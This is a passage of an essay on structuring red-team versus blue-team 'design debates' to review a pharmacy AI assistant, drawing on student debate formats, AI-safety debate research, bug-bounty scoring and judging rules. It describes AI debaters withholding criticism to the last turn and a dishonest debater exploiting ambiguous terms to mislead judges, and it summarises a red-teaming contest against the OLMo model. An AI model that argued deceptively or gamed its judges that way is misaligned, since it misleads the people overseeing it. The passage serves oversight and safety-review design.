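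Computer security rewards people for finding flaws. Companies pay bounties for them, public leaderboards rank the people who find them, and some of the best-known figures in the field made their names by breaking things. The same could work for written designs, with a payment for each confirmed flaw and a public list of designs that nobody has yet broken. However, an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of safety unless one knows how many skilled people tried for it, since a small reward that few people have heard of may go unclaimed because nobody looked.

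Paying for findings also tempts the red team to exaggerate. The pharmacy could pay its red team a flat fee for the day, plus a bonus only for each finding that the judges rule serious and a test then confirms. The bonus should also cover findings about patients who can't get their medicine, or the red team will look only for ways thieves could get it.

The blue team's incentives get less attention but are just as hard to set. Balesni and colleagues propose tying some of its pay to how few rounds it needs before the red team runs out of successful attacks. This rewards sturdy designs over quick patches, but it might equally reward designers who dispute every finding as unfair. They also propose giving the blue team shares in the company so that it cares about the long term, though shares could also make it impatient for a release. A bonus based on the number of serious incidents in the years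 after release avoids both problems, but it pays out slowly, and some of the designers will have changed jobs by then.

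## The order of turns and the cross-examination

The order of turns affects what each side chooses to say. A red team that has the last word can save its strongest finding for the final minute, when the designers can no longer answer it. Student debaters have struggled with this problem for decades, so their rules are a good starting point for a design debate.

### Formats and their timings

In American policy debate, two teams of two students argue over a proposal. The affirmative team defends it, much as a blue team defends its pipeline, and the negative team attacks it. Each student gives a long "constructive" speech, which lays out arguments, and later a shorter rebuttal. After every constructive speech, an opponent cross-examines the speaker. The National Debate Tournament's *Standing Rules* (2026) and the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025) set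 the times for college and high school debates, respectively.

University courses use shorter versions. Stanford's *Debate* gives the rules for CS 326, a course in which students argue for and against a research paper's approach. *Debate Guidelines* (Reilly, 2026) sets out a format for a class on AI policy, with a third team of students as the jury. In the seminar panels at Princeton University, only the presenter has a fixed time limit.

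| Format | Opening | Questions | Replies | Last word | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| College policy debate | 4 speeches of 9 min | 4 cross-examinations of 3 min | 4 rebuttals of 6 min | Affirmative | 72 min, plus 10 min of preparation per team |
| High-school policy debate | 4 speeches of 8 min | 4 cross-examinations of 3 min | 4 rebuttals of 5 min | Affirmative | 64 min, plus 8 min of preparation per team |
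| Princeton panel | Presentation of up to 8 min, then the critics | During the open discussion | Proponents answer the critics, over several rounds | The class, which scores the paper before and after | 30–45 min |
| Stanford class debate | 5 min per team | 3 min from the class, plus short questions during rebuttals | 5 min per team | Negative | 28 min, including 5 min of deliberation |
| Reilly's class debate | 3 min per team | 5 min, shared | 2 min per team, then 1 min per team | Negative | 17 min, plus 4 min of preparation |

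Some details of the class formats would suit a design debate. Before a Princeton panel, each listener writes down what they liked and disliked about the paper, which preserves objections that people might drop after hearing a confident speaker. At Stanford, students who aren't debating join one of the teams at random between the two rounds and help it prepare its rebuttal. A red team could use that five-minute break to consult a pharmacist from another branch, who may know at once that a safeguard won't work on a busy Saturday.

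The National Debate Tournament's rule for late decisions would suit a design debate badly. Judges in the tournament's preliminary rounds have two hours and 45 minutes from the official start to hand in a decision, and a coin toss replaces any decision that comes later. This keeps the tournament on schedule, but a coin toss should not determine whether a medical product is released. If the judges of a design debate run out of time, the assistant should stay unreleased until they have decided.

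### Last-mover advantage and its remedies

Last-mover advantage is the gain from speaking last, when the other side can no longer reply. It also occurs in debates between AI systems. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former policy debater, discusses research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In that research, one model proposes an answer, another criticises it and a judge decides. Some critics saved their most valuable criticism for the final turn, which skewed the verdict in their favour. In a design debate, this would also waste the criticism, because the judges would never hear the reply that might show whether it was valid.

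Policy debate deals with the problem partly by banning new arguments in rebuttals, and judges know to ignore any that appear. Ethan Elasky, a former high-school debater who now researches debate for AI safety, suggests a similar rule in a comment on the post. Each side would have to lay out its whole case at the start, and any later argument would have to respond directly to something new. The judges would then have to rule on what counts as new, which can be hard. For example, the red team might mention the pharmacy's merger in its opening but wait until its last speech to point out that some patients now have two accounts. The blue team would call this a new argument, while the red team would call it a detail of an old one.

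A late finding may still be true. Ignoring a good argument because it came too late does no harm in a student contest, but a pharmacy that does so may send out the wrong pills. The judges of a design debate can leave a late finding out of their verdict and still list it for testing before release.

Policy debate also lets the affirmative team speak both first and last, since it has to prove its case. To allow this, the order flips before the rebuttals, so the negative team gives two speeches in a row. In the college format these add up to 15 minutes, with only a cross-examination in between, and one affirmative speaker then has six minutes to answer both. A blue team in this position would have to skip some findings, and the judges could wrongly assume it had no answer to them when it only ran out of time.

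The first speaker also decides how to divide up the subject. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) reports on debate experiments at OpenAI in which one debater defended the right answer to a question and the other a wrong one. The honest debater seemed to do worse when they could only attack a misleading framework than when they made a positive case. If the pharmacy's designers speak first and go through their safeguards one by one, a failure in the handover between two safeguards may never come up. The red team should therefore get its own opening speech, organised however it likes.

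Both sides can instead submit their arguments at the same time. Barnes and colleagues used this rule in every round. The debaters wrote their arguments without seeing each other's, then wrote their objections the same way. Neither debater gains from seeing the other's move first, but as Elasky notes, both can still save an argument for the last round. Simultaneous statements also can't answer each other, so the debate needs more rounds. In a design debate, the rule works best for documents the teams prepare in advance. If the red team submits its findings at the same time as the blue team submits its list of residual risks, the judges can see which weaknesses the designers already knew about.

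Elasky also suggests letting a debater give up a little reward for an extra round. If Bob says something badly wrong in his last turn, Alice can use the extra round to explain why. If both debaters want to give up reward for a round, chance decides who does. Losing reward discourages them from prolonging the debate for no reason. It is easy to deduct reward from an AI system that trains on a numerical reward, but human teams need to give up something else, such as minutes of their closing speech. A team that has already used up those minutes can't get an extra round, even if it has a good reply.

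Public Forum, another high-school format, handles the issue with a coin toss. According to the National Speech & Debate Association, the team that wins the toss chooses either its side of the topic or whether to speak first or last, and the other team gets the remaining choice. The toss is fair over a season, but it doesn't make any single debate more accurate. In a design debate the sides are fixed anyway, because the people who built the pipeline have to defend it.

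Elasky and another former debater, David Africa, doubt that researchers would gain much from copying human debate formats. Africa, who once won what he calls the biggest debate tournament in the world, thinks these formats reveal more about how debate fails than about what it could achieve. Debaters adapt to whatever judges reward, so they misuse impressive phrases such as "structural reasons" and talk very fast, reaching about 300 words a minute in policy debate. Elasky adds that the most competitive formats have degenerated into games with hardly any rules beyond the speech times, and that teams often don't debate the announced topic. The post's author agrees that the plans students propose are ridiculous, but replies that decades of refinement have still produced rules worth testing alongside a simpler protocol.

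Some of the criticism applies only to AI debate and matters little when the debaters are a few engineers and pharmacists. Elasky says theorists want AI debaters to explore a tree of arguments too large to write out, whereas human debaters have to put their whole case into their opening speeches. Africa worries that extra roles and rules would make it harder to train a model by having it debate itself.

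The warning about judges matters here, though less than at a tournament. Two teams that meet once before a release have little chance to learn what the judges like, and a test can later overturn a verdict won by talking well. The risk grows if the same people judge every release. Rules about turns also can't help a judge who doesn't understand the subject. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge, an AI model, was above a certain level of ability.

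### What cross-examination adds

In a cross-examination, one side asks direct questions and the other has to answer them on the record. The questions can establish what a word means. The pharmacy's designers claim that a pharmacist "checks" every unusual order, so the other side can ask whether that means glancing at a list or reading the patient's record. Asking "How does the assistant know that the person typing is the patient?" can expose an assumption. Once the designers have answered, they can't quietly change their answer when the next objection arrives.

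Student debates have rules to keep the answers spontaneous and usable. NCFCA (2026), a US student league, doesn't let teams take preparation time immediately before a cross-examination, which limits the time to rehearse an evasive answer and requires the questioner to arrive with good questions. In Reilly's class, each team normally has a non-speaking note-taker who tracks what the opponents concede. Each team also hands in a reference sheet beforehand, and the jury has to disregard any specific factual claim that the team can't support from that sheet when challenged. A design debate could apply this rule to the frozen file.

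Stanford allows opponents and listeners to interrupt a rebuttal with questions of up to 15 seconds, except in the first and last minute. The speaker may refuse a question, although accepting one makes a good impression. Designers shouldn't be allowed to refuse questions, because the ones they most want to refuse are likely to be important. They should be free to say "I don't know", since that is often the most useful answer.

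### Questioning a debater as of an earlier turn

Barnes and colleagues needed cross-examination because their early debates didn't work. They used tricky physics questions and wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading. In free-form debates, even clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour couldn't reliably pick the right answer. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or asked new ones to change the subject. The researchers then made the debaters narrow the dispute to one specific claim at a time, but this revealed that ambiguity was also a problem.

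One debate concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. This argument has two steps:

1. *X* is true (the iceberg's displacement increases).
2. *X* implies *Y* (the water spills over).

"The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. If it means the ice alone, the first step is true, because more ice ends up under water. But the second step fails, because the ice only takes the place of the air. If it means the ice and air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but displacement does not increase. No single meaning makes both steps true, but the dishonest debater can avoid refutation by using whichever meaning suits the step under attack.

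An honest debater with 250 characters to explain this to a judge will often fail. The judge can't just punish ambiguity either, because honest statements that short are also ambiguous.

Barnes and colleagues propose solving this by questioning the opponent as he was at an earlier turn. The honest debater picks an earlier statement and asks about it in up to 200 characters, for example whether "displacement" covers the air as well as the ice. A copy of the opponent, restored to the moment just after he wrote the statement, replies within the same limit. The copy doesn't know which step will come under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. The honest debater may ask several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge any of the answers.

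If the copies usually say "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the second step. If they usually say "ice and air", she attacks the first. If they contradict each other, she shows the judge the contradiction. If her opponent refuses to give a clear answer, she can quote the evasive answer to the judge.

Cross-examination also raises the limit of what debate with perfect play can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. In a dispute about a very long computation, the intermediate states may be too large to write into the debate, so a liar can describe them vaguely and adjust the details later. Copies of the liar from the start of the debate can't coordinate these adjustments, so the honest debater can hold the liar to an entire state by asking the copies about single digits of it.

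Barnes and colleagues say that the method looked promising in several practical examples, which is weaker evidence than a measured rise in the judges' accuracy. They also describe a case it doesn't solve, in which Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from pipes. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that an argument based on Bernoulli's principle was wrong, but she couldn't find the flaw, and questions help to pin down an opponent only when the debater knows what to ask about.

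People can't be restored to an earlier state, so the researchers suggest teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room before the debate. If Alice thinks Bob has changed what he meant, she can challenge him. Bob's partner then reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner sees the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If that guess is correct, Alice's team wins.

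The researchers hadn't tested this version, and readers soon found a weakness. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team whose chance of winning has fallen below 50% should issue a challenge, whether or not anybody cheated.

A design debate can use the partner without the guessing game. One of the pharmacy's designers waits outside while the red team cross-examines a colleague, then answers the same questions about key terms. If one says that a pharmacist reads the patient's record and the other says that she looks at a list, the judges learn that the design is unclear. Nobody should automatically lose the debate over this, because the answers can differ without anyone having lied.

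### Dialogue rules for reviewing a safety case

Safety engineers have also written rules for this kind of questioning. In *Computer-assisted safety argument review*, Yuan, Kelly and Xu (2015) designed a dialogue between a proposer, who defends a safety argument, and a reviewer, who criticises it. The proposer first enters claims, evidence and assumptions into a "commitment store", a record of everything the proposer currently stands by. The reviewer can then apply any of six moves to a part of the argument, and each move permits only certain replies.

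| Reviewer's move | What it means | Permitted replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenge | "Why is this true?" | Justify the claim, support it with another claim, or withdraw it |
| Question | "Is it the case that …?" | Yes, no, or withdraw |
| Query | "Please clarify" | A claim, an assumption or some context |
| Counter-argument | An argument for the opposite conclusion | Defend the claim or withdraw it |
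| Resolution demand | "These two statements conflict" | Withdraw one of them, or justify the apparent conflict |
| Comment | Any other remark | An addition to the argument, or a comment in return |

The proposer has to respond to every open item before ending a turn. Each item stays on the diagram until the proposer deals with it, so designers can't avoid a hard question as they could in an ordinary meeting. Answering "I don't know" withdraws the claim and removes it from the store. The software keeps the whole exchange, so people can later find out why the proposer dropped a claim.

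The trials show little more than that people can use the software. Two safety engineers each spent about an hour with the latest version, completed their tasks without difficulty and liked it. Two experts on user interfaces rated it 4.3 out of 5 on average. The trials didn't measure whether the rules helped reviewers find more flaws. Users also noticed that when a proposer withdrew a claim, the software didn't highlight other claims that depended on it, which is a serious omission in a safety case.

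A design debate needs a small change to these rules. Yuan and colleagues let the proposer revise the argument after each round because they want both people to agree in the end. When the design is frozen, the blue team can only explain a claim or withdraw it.

### A cross-examination about human review

In this invented exchange, the pharmacy's designers have just told the judges that human review makes unusual orders safe. The red team's questioner starts with the wording of their claim and asks what a pharmacist does when she "checks" an order. The designer says that she opens the patient's record, compares the order with earlier ones and phones the patient if something looks wrong. The questioner asks how long this takes, and he says, "Not long." When the questioner asks for a number, he gives the average from the trial at one branch, which was three minutes.

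She then asks how many pharmacists do this work at the busiest time of day, and how many unusual orders the chain expects. The staff rota in the frozen file lists six pharmacists, and the designers' own forecast is 300 orders an hour. At three minutes each, six pharmacists can check 120 an hour. The designer agrees with the arithmetic but says most of these orders are routine and a glance at the list is enough.

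A glance might take ten seconds, so a single pharmacist could handle 360 orders an hour, enough to review them all. But the questioner reads the designer's first answer back to him from the note-taker's record. A pharmacist who only glances at the list won't see that the patient takes another medicine that makes this one dangerous. A pharmacist who opens the patient's record will see it, but there is time to do that for only 120 of the 300 orders. The claim has the same defect as the one about the iceberg, because no single meaning of "check" makes the review both complete and effective.

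The questioner finally asks about the other 180 orders. The designer says they wait in a queue. She asks what happens if the courier arrives while an order is still waiting. He finds no rule in the file that would hold the parcel back and says he doesn't know. Under the rules of Yuan and colleagues, he has now withdrawn the claim that a pharmacist checks every unusual order before it leaves. The red team can then propose filling the queue on a copy of the ordering system to test whether an unchecked order becomes available for collection.

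### A schedule for a half-day exercise

The timetable below combines the formats and rules described above and is not an established format. It assumes that the blue team handed over the frozen design a week earlier. Two days before the exercise, the red team submits its findings at the same hour as the blue team submits its list of residual risks.

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 9:00–9:10 | The chair reads out the threat model and the rules |
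| 9:10–9:30 | The blue team presents its safety case |
| 9:30–9:45 | The red team cross-examines one designer, while another waits outside and then answers the same questions about key terms |
| 9:45–10:15 | The red team presents its findings |
| 10:15–10:30 | The blue team cross-examines the red team |
| 10:30–10:50 | Break. The blue team marks each finding as conceded or contested, and the red team picks four contested ones |
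| 10:50–11:50 | Fifteen minutes on each of the four: blue team 5, red team 4, judges' questions 4, blue team 2 |
| 11:50–12:05 | Extra exchanges, if either side pays for them |
| 12:05–12:15 | Closing speeches of five minutes each, red team first |
| 12:15–12:45 | The judges deliberate in private |
| 12:45–13:00 | The judges announce their rulings and name a person to run each test |

The blue team speaks last on every contested finding, so the red team gains nothing by waiting. In return, the red team chooses which findings to contest during the debate. Findings that first appear after 10:15 don't count towards the rulings but go on the list for testing. An extra exchange lasts three minutes, and the side that asks for it loses two minutes of its closing speech, so each side can ask for up to two.

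Findings that the blue team concedes need no debate and go straight to the people who will repair the design. This saves time, but it also lets the blue team keep an embarrassing finding out of the discussion by conceding it, so the chair should read out every concession before the debate on contested findings begins. If the red team brings a dozen serious findings and the blue team contests them all, one morning isn't enough. The judges can ask for written replies to the findings that remain, or schedule a second session before anyone decides on a release.

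## How judges score the arguments

Judges of a design debate can score how well each side debated, whether each finding is real, and whether the design is safe enough. One debate can produce a different result on each. Suppose the red team files five findings against the pharmacy's assistant, and everyone agrees that the red team's questioner outclassed the designers. But the blue team rebuts three of the findings, agrees to test a fourth, and concedes only that a patient with two accounts can receive four refills in a day. The red team has won on performance, and the blue team has won on the count of findings. The judges then send the design back so that the programmers can repair the refill limit, which gives neither side the decision it wanted, since the blue team asked them to approve the design and the red team asked them to scrap it.

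Only the scores for the findings and the design are relevant to safety, because how well each team spoke doesn't affect how the assistant will treat customers. A score for speaking performance can still help a chain choose members for its next red team.

### Rubrics

Judges in student debate contests usually score speakers' performance separately from choosing the winner. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *Judging Debate*, a judge picks the winning team and gives each speaker points, typically between 20 and 30. The association's *Policy Debate Ballot* (2014) has a box for a "low-point win", in which the team with fewer speaker points wins the debate. Under NCFCA's *Assigning Speaker Points*, the points count towards separate awards and break ties between teams with equal records.

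World Schools, another student format, combines the two. The ballot for the National Speech & Debate Association's *World Schools Debate* bases 40% of a speech's score on style, 40% on content and 20% on strategy, and the team with more points always wins. A speaker with the lowest mark for content and the highest marks for style and strategy gets 72 points (24 + 32 + 16), while a speaker with the highest mark for content and the lowest marks for the other two gets 68 (32 + 24 + 12). A side can exploit this rubric by practising its delivery instead of checking its facts.

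A design debate should copy the same ballot's rule that judges must mark down a weak argument even if the other team doesn't expose it, because a tired red team may overlook a gap. It should reject the rule that judges must ignore their own specialised knowledge. That rule is fair to students, but a pharmacist on the panel who knows that two medicines are dangerous together should say so.

Judges can also use a rubric to score findings instead of speakers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in which 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The judges asked whether each report was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behaviour violated the model's documentation. These criteria reward careful evidence, and the judges most often rejected reports that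 showed a single known kind of failure but no systematic flaw.

Designers can exploit the documentation test by excluding a use from the documentation without changing the system. OLMo's documentation could be read as supporting legal advice, and one participant showed that the model readily gave it, sometimes wrongly. The judges accepted the finding, and the developer changed the documentation to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expect this to reduce harm among responsible users, but the model still gave the same answers. The pharmacy's designers could similarly dismiss every finding about doses by adding "not for questions about doses" to the terms of use, which few customers will read.

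### Before-and-after votes

In many public debates, the audience votes before and after, and the side with the larger gain wins, as Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* explains. In June 2023 an audience voted this way on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% agreed at the start and 33% disagreed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for the speakers who denied the threat. About 64% of the audience still believed in the threat afterward, so the headline of The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) is also accurate.

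This method favors the side that has more people left to persuade. *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results* points out that a speaker whose position has no supporters at the start cannot lose. If 95 of the pharmacy's 100 employees trust the assistant before the debate, the blue team can gain at most five votes, while the red team can gain up to 95.

Supporters can also cheat by voting against their real view the first time and for it the second. In *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, Epstein, who directs the Soho Forum, discusses a debate there in which someone on one side had publicly suggested doing this. That side won by 2.43 percentage points. Epstein has no evidence that the suggestion changed the result, but he regards any margin below 5% as a dead heat, and 14 of the forum's first 60 debates had margins that small. The chain may learn from a swing in the vote whether its employees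 trust the assistant more than before, but not whether that trust is justified.

### Ranking builders and breakers

A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, would turn ARC's game of builder and breaker into a tournament. People sign up as builders, breakers or judges, and the organisers put them into groups of three. The builder proposes a way to make advanced AI safe, the breaker tries to show that it wouldn't work, and the judge moderates. After several debates, each judge ranks the builders and the breakers separately. The organisers then combine the judges' rankings. The best builders and breakers advance to the next round, and those at the top of each list win prizes.

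Builders and breakers are ranked separately, so a builder never competes with the breaker in the same debate. When most proposals fail, a single prize for the winner of each debate would nearly always go to the breaker. With separate rankings, a builder can win by making the proposal that was hardest to break. The plan for these debates calls for holding them in writing, since anonymous text helps judges stay impartial and spares the losers embarrassment.

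The rankings can still depend on who meets whom. Suppose a judge gives each design up to 10 points for how well it withstands an attack:

| | Strong attacker | Weak attacker | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design A | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Design B | 3 | 7 | 5 |

A judge who sees only design A against the strong attacker and design B against the weak one prefers B, by 7 to 5. Across all four pairings, however, A averages 6.5 and B averages 5, and A does better against each attacker separately. The proposal therefore has the judge watch all four pairings, so that both designs face the same two attackers. The attackers can also be compared fairly, because both face the same two designs, which average 4 against the strong attacker and 7.5 against the weak one.

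Testing every design against every attacker takes many debates. Two designs and two attackers need four, and ten of each need a hundred. Attackers also improve with practice, so in a comparison of two designs, half of them should start with design A and half with design B. For a safety decision, each design's lowest score may matter more than its average, because developers can't choose who will attack the system.

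Ranking rewards being better than the competition, even if every design is unsafe. A builder can exploit this by keeping the design vague, which gives breakers less to attack, and a breaker can repeat whatever objection impressed the judges in the last round. The person who proposed these debates hopes that repetition will be useful, because a builder who solves a problem that every breaker raises has an excellent chance of the top prize.

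### Points for severity

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) also gave separate prizes to builders and breakers, but used points to score them. Teams wrote programs, such as software for a bank and its cash machine, then looked for defects in each other's work. A security defect was worth four times as much as an ordinary error, and builders lost the points that breakers gained. Parker and colleagues say one could argue for a higher or lower ratio, although the contest worked better at four to one than at two to one.

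A points system rewards quantity, so it needs a rule for duplicates. In one of these contests, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases, and the organisers' software automatically rejected 15,314 of them. The builders then resolved 2,252 of the remaining test cases with 375 repairs, about one for every six. Parker and colleagues therefore treated all test cases resolved by the same repair as one defect, and split the points if several teams had found it.

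Code4rena, a company that runs contests for finding flaws in software, goes a step further. According to Code4rena's *Awarding*, a finding of high severity is worth 10 shares of the prize money and one of medium severity is worth 3. If *n* people report the same high-severity finding, each receives

10 × 0.85^(*n* − 1) / *n*

shares. One finder gets 10 shares, while three finders get about 2.4 each, or 7.2 in total. The total shrinks so that nobody can profit by reporting the same flaw under three names.

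Red teams can still flood the judges with weak findings. At the OLMo contest, the judges introduced a $50 prize for single interesting failures, alongside $500 for systematic ones. Participants produced so many low-effort attacks on the model's safeguards that the judges stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the first day. AI has made this problem worse. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently closed its bounty scheme after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed findings below 5%. Ethereum, a blockchain project, now charges a non-refundable fee for each report to its bounty programme. A half-day debate can simply limit the number of findings.

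Both sides also have reasons to misstate severity. The red team gains by calling a medium finding high, and Code4rena's *Judging criteria* lets judges penalise this. The blue team gains by understating severity, or by claiming that three findings are one. A good test of that claim, from Code4rena, is whether a reasonable repair of one underlying cause would remove all three.

### A probability that can be checked

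A severity score says how bad a flaw would be if it existed, but judges also need to say how likely it is to exist. If a test later settles the matter, the chain can measure how good their probabilities were. The usual measure is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the judge's probability that the finding is real, and *o* is 1 if the test confirms it and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A judge who says 80% scores 0.04 if the test confirms the finding and 0.64 if it doesn't.

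Suppose the chain tests four findings, and two turn out to be real. Ana gave the real ones 90% and 80%, and the others 30% and 20%. Her scores are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.04, for an average of 0.045. Ben was certain each time and got three out of four right. His scores are 0, 0, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.25, the same as if he had said 50% every time.

The Brier score rewards honesty as well as knowledge. If a judge believes that the probability is *q* but announces *p*, she can expect a score of

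*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on what she announces, so she does best by setting *p* equal to *q*. She gains nothing by exaggerating to look decisive or by staying near 50% to look cautious.

A red team can use a detailed story to make judges overestimate an attack's chance of success. Each added step makes the attack easier to picture but less likely to work. An attack that needs four independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, has only about a 41% chance of working. Judges should therefore estimate the probability of each step separately. The scores can also mislead if testing covers only the findings that judges consider likely, because a real flaw they dismissed will never count against them. Testing a few dismissed findings at random would reveal some of these mistakes.

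Some findings are hard to test. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives the example of a claim that a developer will take its AI system offline within a day of discovering that it is no longer safe. This depends on what executives will do when a shutdown costs them money. The paper suggests the Delphi method, in which experts make separate forecasts, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Experts can also use the method to estimate the probability that a defeater is true. It makes their reasoning more orderly, but further rounds won't correct a false belief about executives that all the experts share.

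### Verdicts by finding

A panel has to turn its rulings on the findings into a decision about the design. The *ml-lab debate protocol*, part of a software tool for checking machine-learning experiments, does this with a fixed rule. One AI agent criticises an experiment and rates the severity of each finding from 0 to 10. Another agent defends the experiment and must concede each finding, rebut it, or accept it provisionally and propose a test.

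| Final reply | Outcome for the finding |
| --- | --- |
| Concedes a finding of severity 9 or 10 | The critic wins |
| Agrees to a specific test | The test decides |
| Rebuts the finding, or concedes a minor one | The defender wins |

The worst outcome for any single finding becomes the outcome of the whole debate. In the protocol's worked example, the critic raised seven findings about an experiment in which AI models graded computer programs. The most severe was that the results included a grade of −1, which was outside the permitted range, as if it were a real grade. The defender conceded this finding and, after three rounds, had won the other six. The critic still won the debate. This was the right result, because correcting the error raised one program-writing agent's score from 0.627 to 0.805.

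The same rule makes sense for the pharmacy, because a thief needs only one way in. Suppose there are ten ways to obtain someone else's medicine, and thieves try each of them 100 times a year. A design that blocks nine of them stops 900 of the 1,000 attempts at first, but thieves talk to each other, and once they have all switched to the tenth method, it stops none. A points total does not show this weakness. Under Code4rena's weights, for example, four medium findings are worth 12 shares and one high finding is worth 10. That may be a sensible way to divide prize money, but it is a poor way to decide on a release.

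*Debate Protocol Design*, from the same project, gives two reasons for computing the outcome with a fixed rule instead of asking a language model. The same rulings always lead to the same outcome, and anybody who doubts the outcome can trace which ruling caused it. Scoring still requires judgement, and the rule concentrates the argument on the severity score, so a blue team will fight hard to get a 9 reduced to an 8.

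If conceding a severe finding loses the debate at once, the scoring rule can punish honesty, because designers who keep denying the finding may avoid losing. Judges should therefore rule on each rebuttal and treat a failed one as a concession. The blue team should also have to state what kind of rebuttal it is making. *Debate Protocol Design* distinguishes, among others, "the choice was intentional", "this is out of scope", "the evidence doesn't support that severity" and "the critic misunderstood". Judges can then check a claim that something is out of scope against the threat model, and a claim of misunderstanding against the text of the design.

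### Choosing the judges

Experts can tell whether a failure is technically possible only if they know the relevant subject. The judges at the OLMo contest worked on language models, computer security and law, but they still had to consult others about some reports. McGregor and colleagues advise a developer that can't judge reports about a particular use to consider prohibiting that use. By this standard, a chain with nobody qualified to judge a report about insulin should consider barring its assistant from discussing insulin.

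Users know things that experts may miss, such as how often an adult daughter orders her father's medicines, but they are less able to judge whether a filter would stop a particular answer. The pharmacy could appoint a panel made up of a pharmacist from outside the company, a security engineer and a customer who takes several medicines.

The OLMo judges came from the institute that built the model and an organisation that worked on its safety programme. Their inside knowledge was useful. While processing reports, they discovered that one of the model's filters was more permissive than they had expected. But they were also judging whether their own documentation was wrong, and a company under pressure to release a product might be less candid. Code4rena's *Judges* requires applicants to have competed in at least three contests and found at least three high-severity flaws. Judges hear from both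 the finders and the owners of the software, and finders may not contact them privately. Judges may have competed in the contest they are judging, but must then give up any prize money from it.

AI judges would be cheaper, but there is evidence that they accept too many false claims. In *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), which uses 9,942 reports from the bug bounty platform HackerOne, three language models, including GPT-5, recognised valid reports well but often failed to recognise invalid ones. A larger panel of similar models may not help. *Refute-or-Promote* describes more than 80 AI agents, some of them instructed to be critical, that unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a flaw. A single test showed that the flaw didn't exist. Newer models may judge better, but adding more of them would still help little if they all make the same mistakes.

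### Agreement and written reasons

Human judges also disagree with each other, and the same judge can change their rating over time. Security specialists often rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to standard questions into a score from 0 to 10. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate common flaws and found that they answered several of the questions inconsistently. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of this group gave different severity ratings. Problems with the questions explained the errors better than the raters' experience did, so a panel may gain more from clear definitions than from more senior judges. For example, the pharmacy could define "severe" as "a patient could need hospital treatment".

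Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two judges each call two of 20 findings severe, but not the same two. They agree on 16 findings, or 80%. If each had picked two at random, they would have agreed on 82% on average, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected from chance:

(0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11

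A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these judges have no shared idea of what "severe" means.

Each judge should rate every finding independently before the panel discusses it. The panel should then combine the ratings in a way that doesn't give one extreme judge too much influence. In moot courts, where law students argue invented cases, a scoring sheet from the International Law Students Association (ILSA) awards points based on which team each judge scored higher, regardless of the margin. In its example, two judges prefer the first team and one prefers the second, so the first team wins the oral round by four points to two. This works well for choosing a winner, but a safety panel shouldn't discard large disagreements. If one judge rates a finding 2 and another rates it 9, one of them may know something the other doesn't.

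Written reasons make such differences visible. The National Speech & Debate Association asks judges to refer to specific arguments from the debate, and Reilly requires the student jury to deliver a short opinion with its verdict. For the pharmacy, "We reject the finding because the courier can't collect an unchecked order" is more useful than "The designers were more convincing", because only the first contains a claim that a test could disprove. Code4rena also allows questions for 48 hours after the preliminary rulings, so both sides can point out a misreading before the rulings become final.

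### When the evidence is even

When judges can't tell whether a finding is real, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Code4rena's *Submission guidelines* place it on the finder and require stronger proof for more severe claims. Under these rules, if a judge has to do extra research to confirm a report, the finder hasn't proved it. In a safety case, the burden is on the designers because they claim that the system is safe, and an unanswered doubt leaves that claim unsupported.

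Both rules are reasonable because they serve different decisions. Code4rena is deciding how to divide a prize, and a false report of a severe flaw, if the judges accepted it, would take a large share from the people who found real ones. A pharmacy is deciding whether to release an assistant. Let *L* be the cost of wrongly dismissing a real flaw, and *D* the cost of delaying the release for a flaw that doesn't exist. If the probability that the flaw is real is *p*, delay is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, or

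*p* > *D* / (*L* + *D*)

If wrongly dismissing the flaw would do 20 times as much harm as a needless delay, the judges should hold up the release when they think the probability that the flaw is real exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The more severe the possible harm, the less proof they should need. A finding can therefore be too weak to earn the red team its bonus but still serious enough to test.

The red team must submit a complete finding that falls within the threat model before the burden of proof passes to the designers, so it can't block a release merely by predicting a disaster. If the evidence is still evenly balanced after the designers respond, the finding stays open until a test resolves it or a named person accepts the risk.

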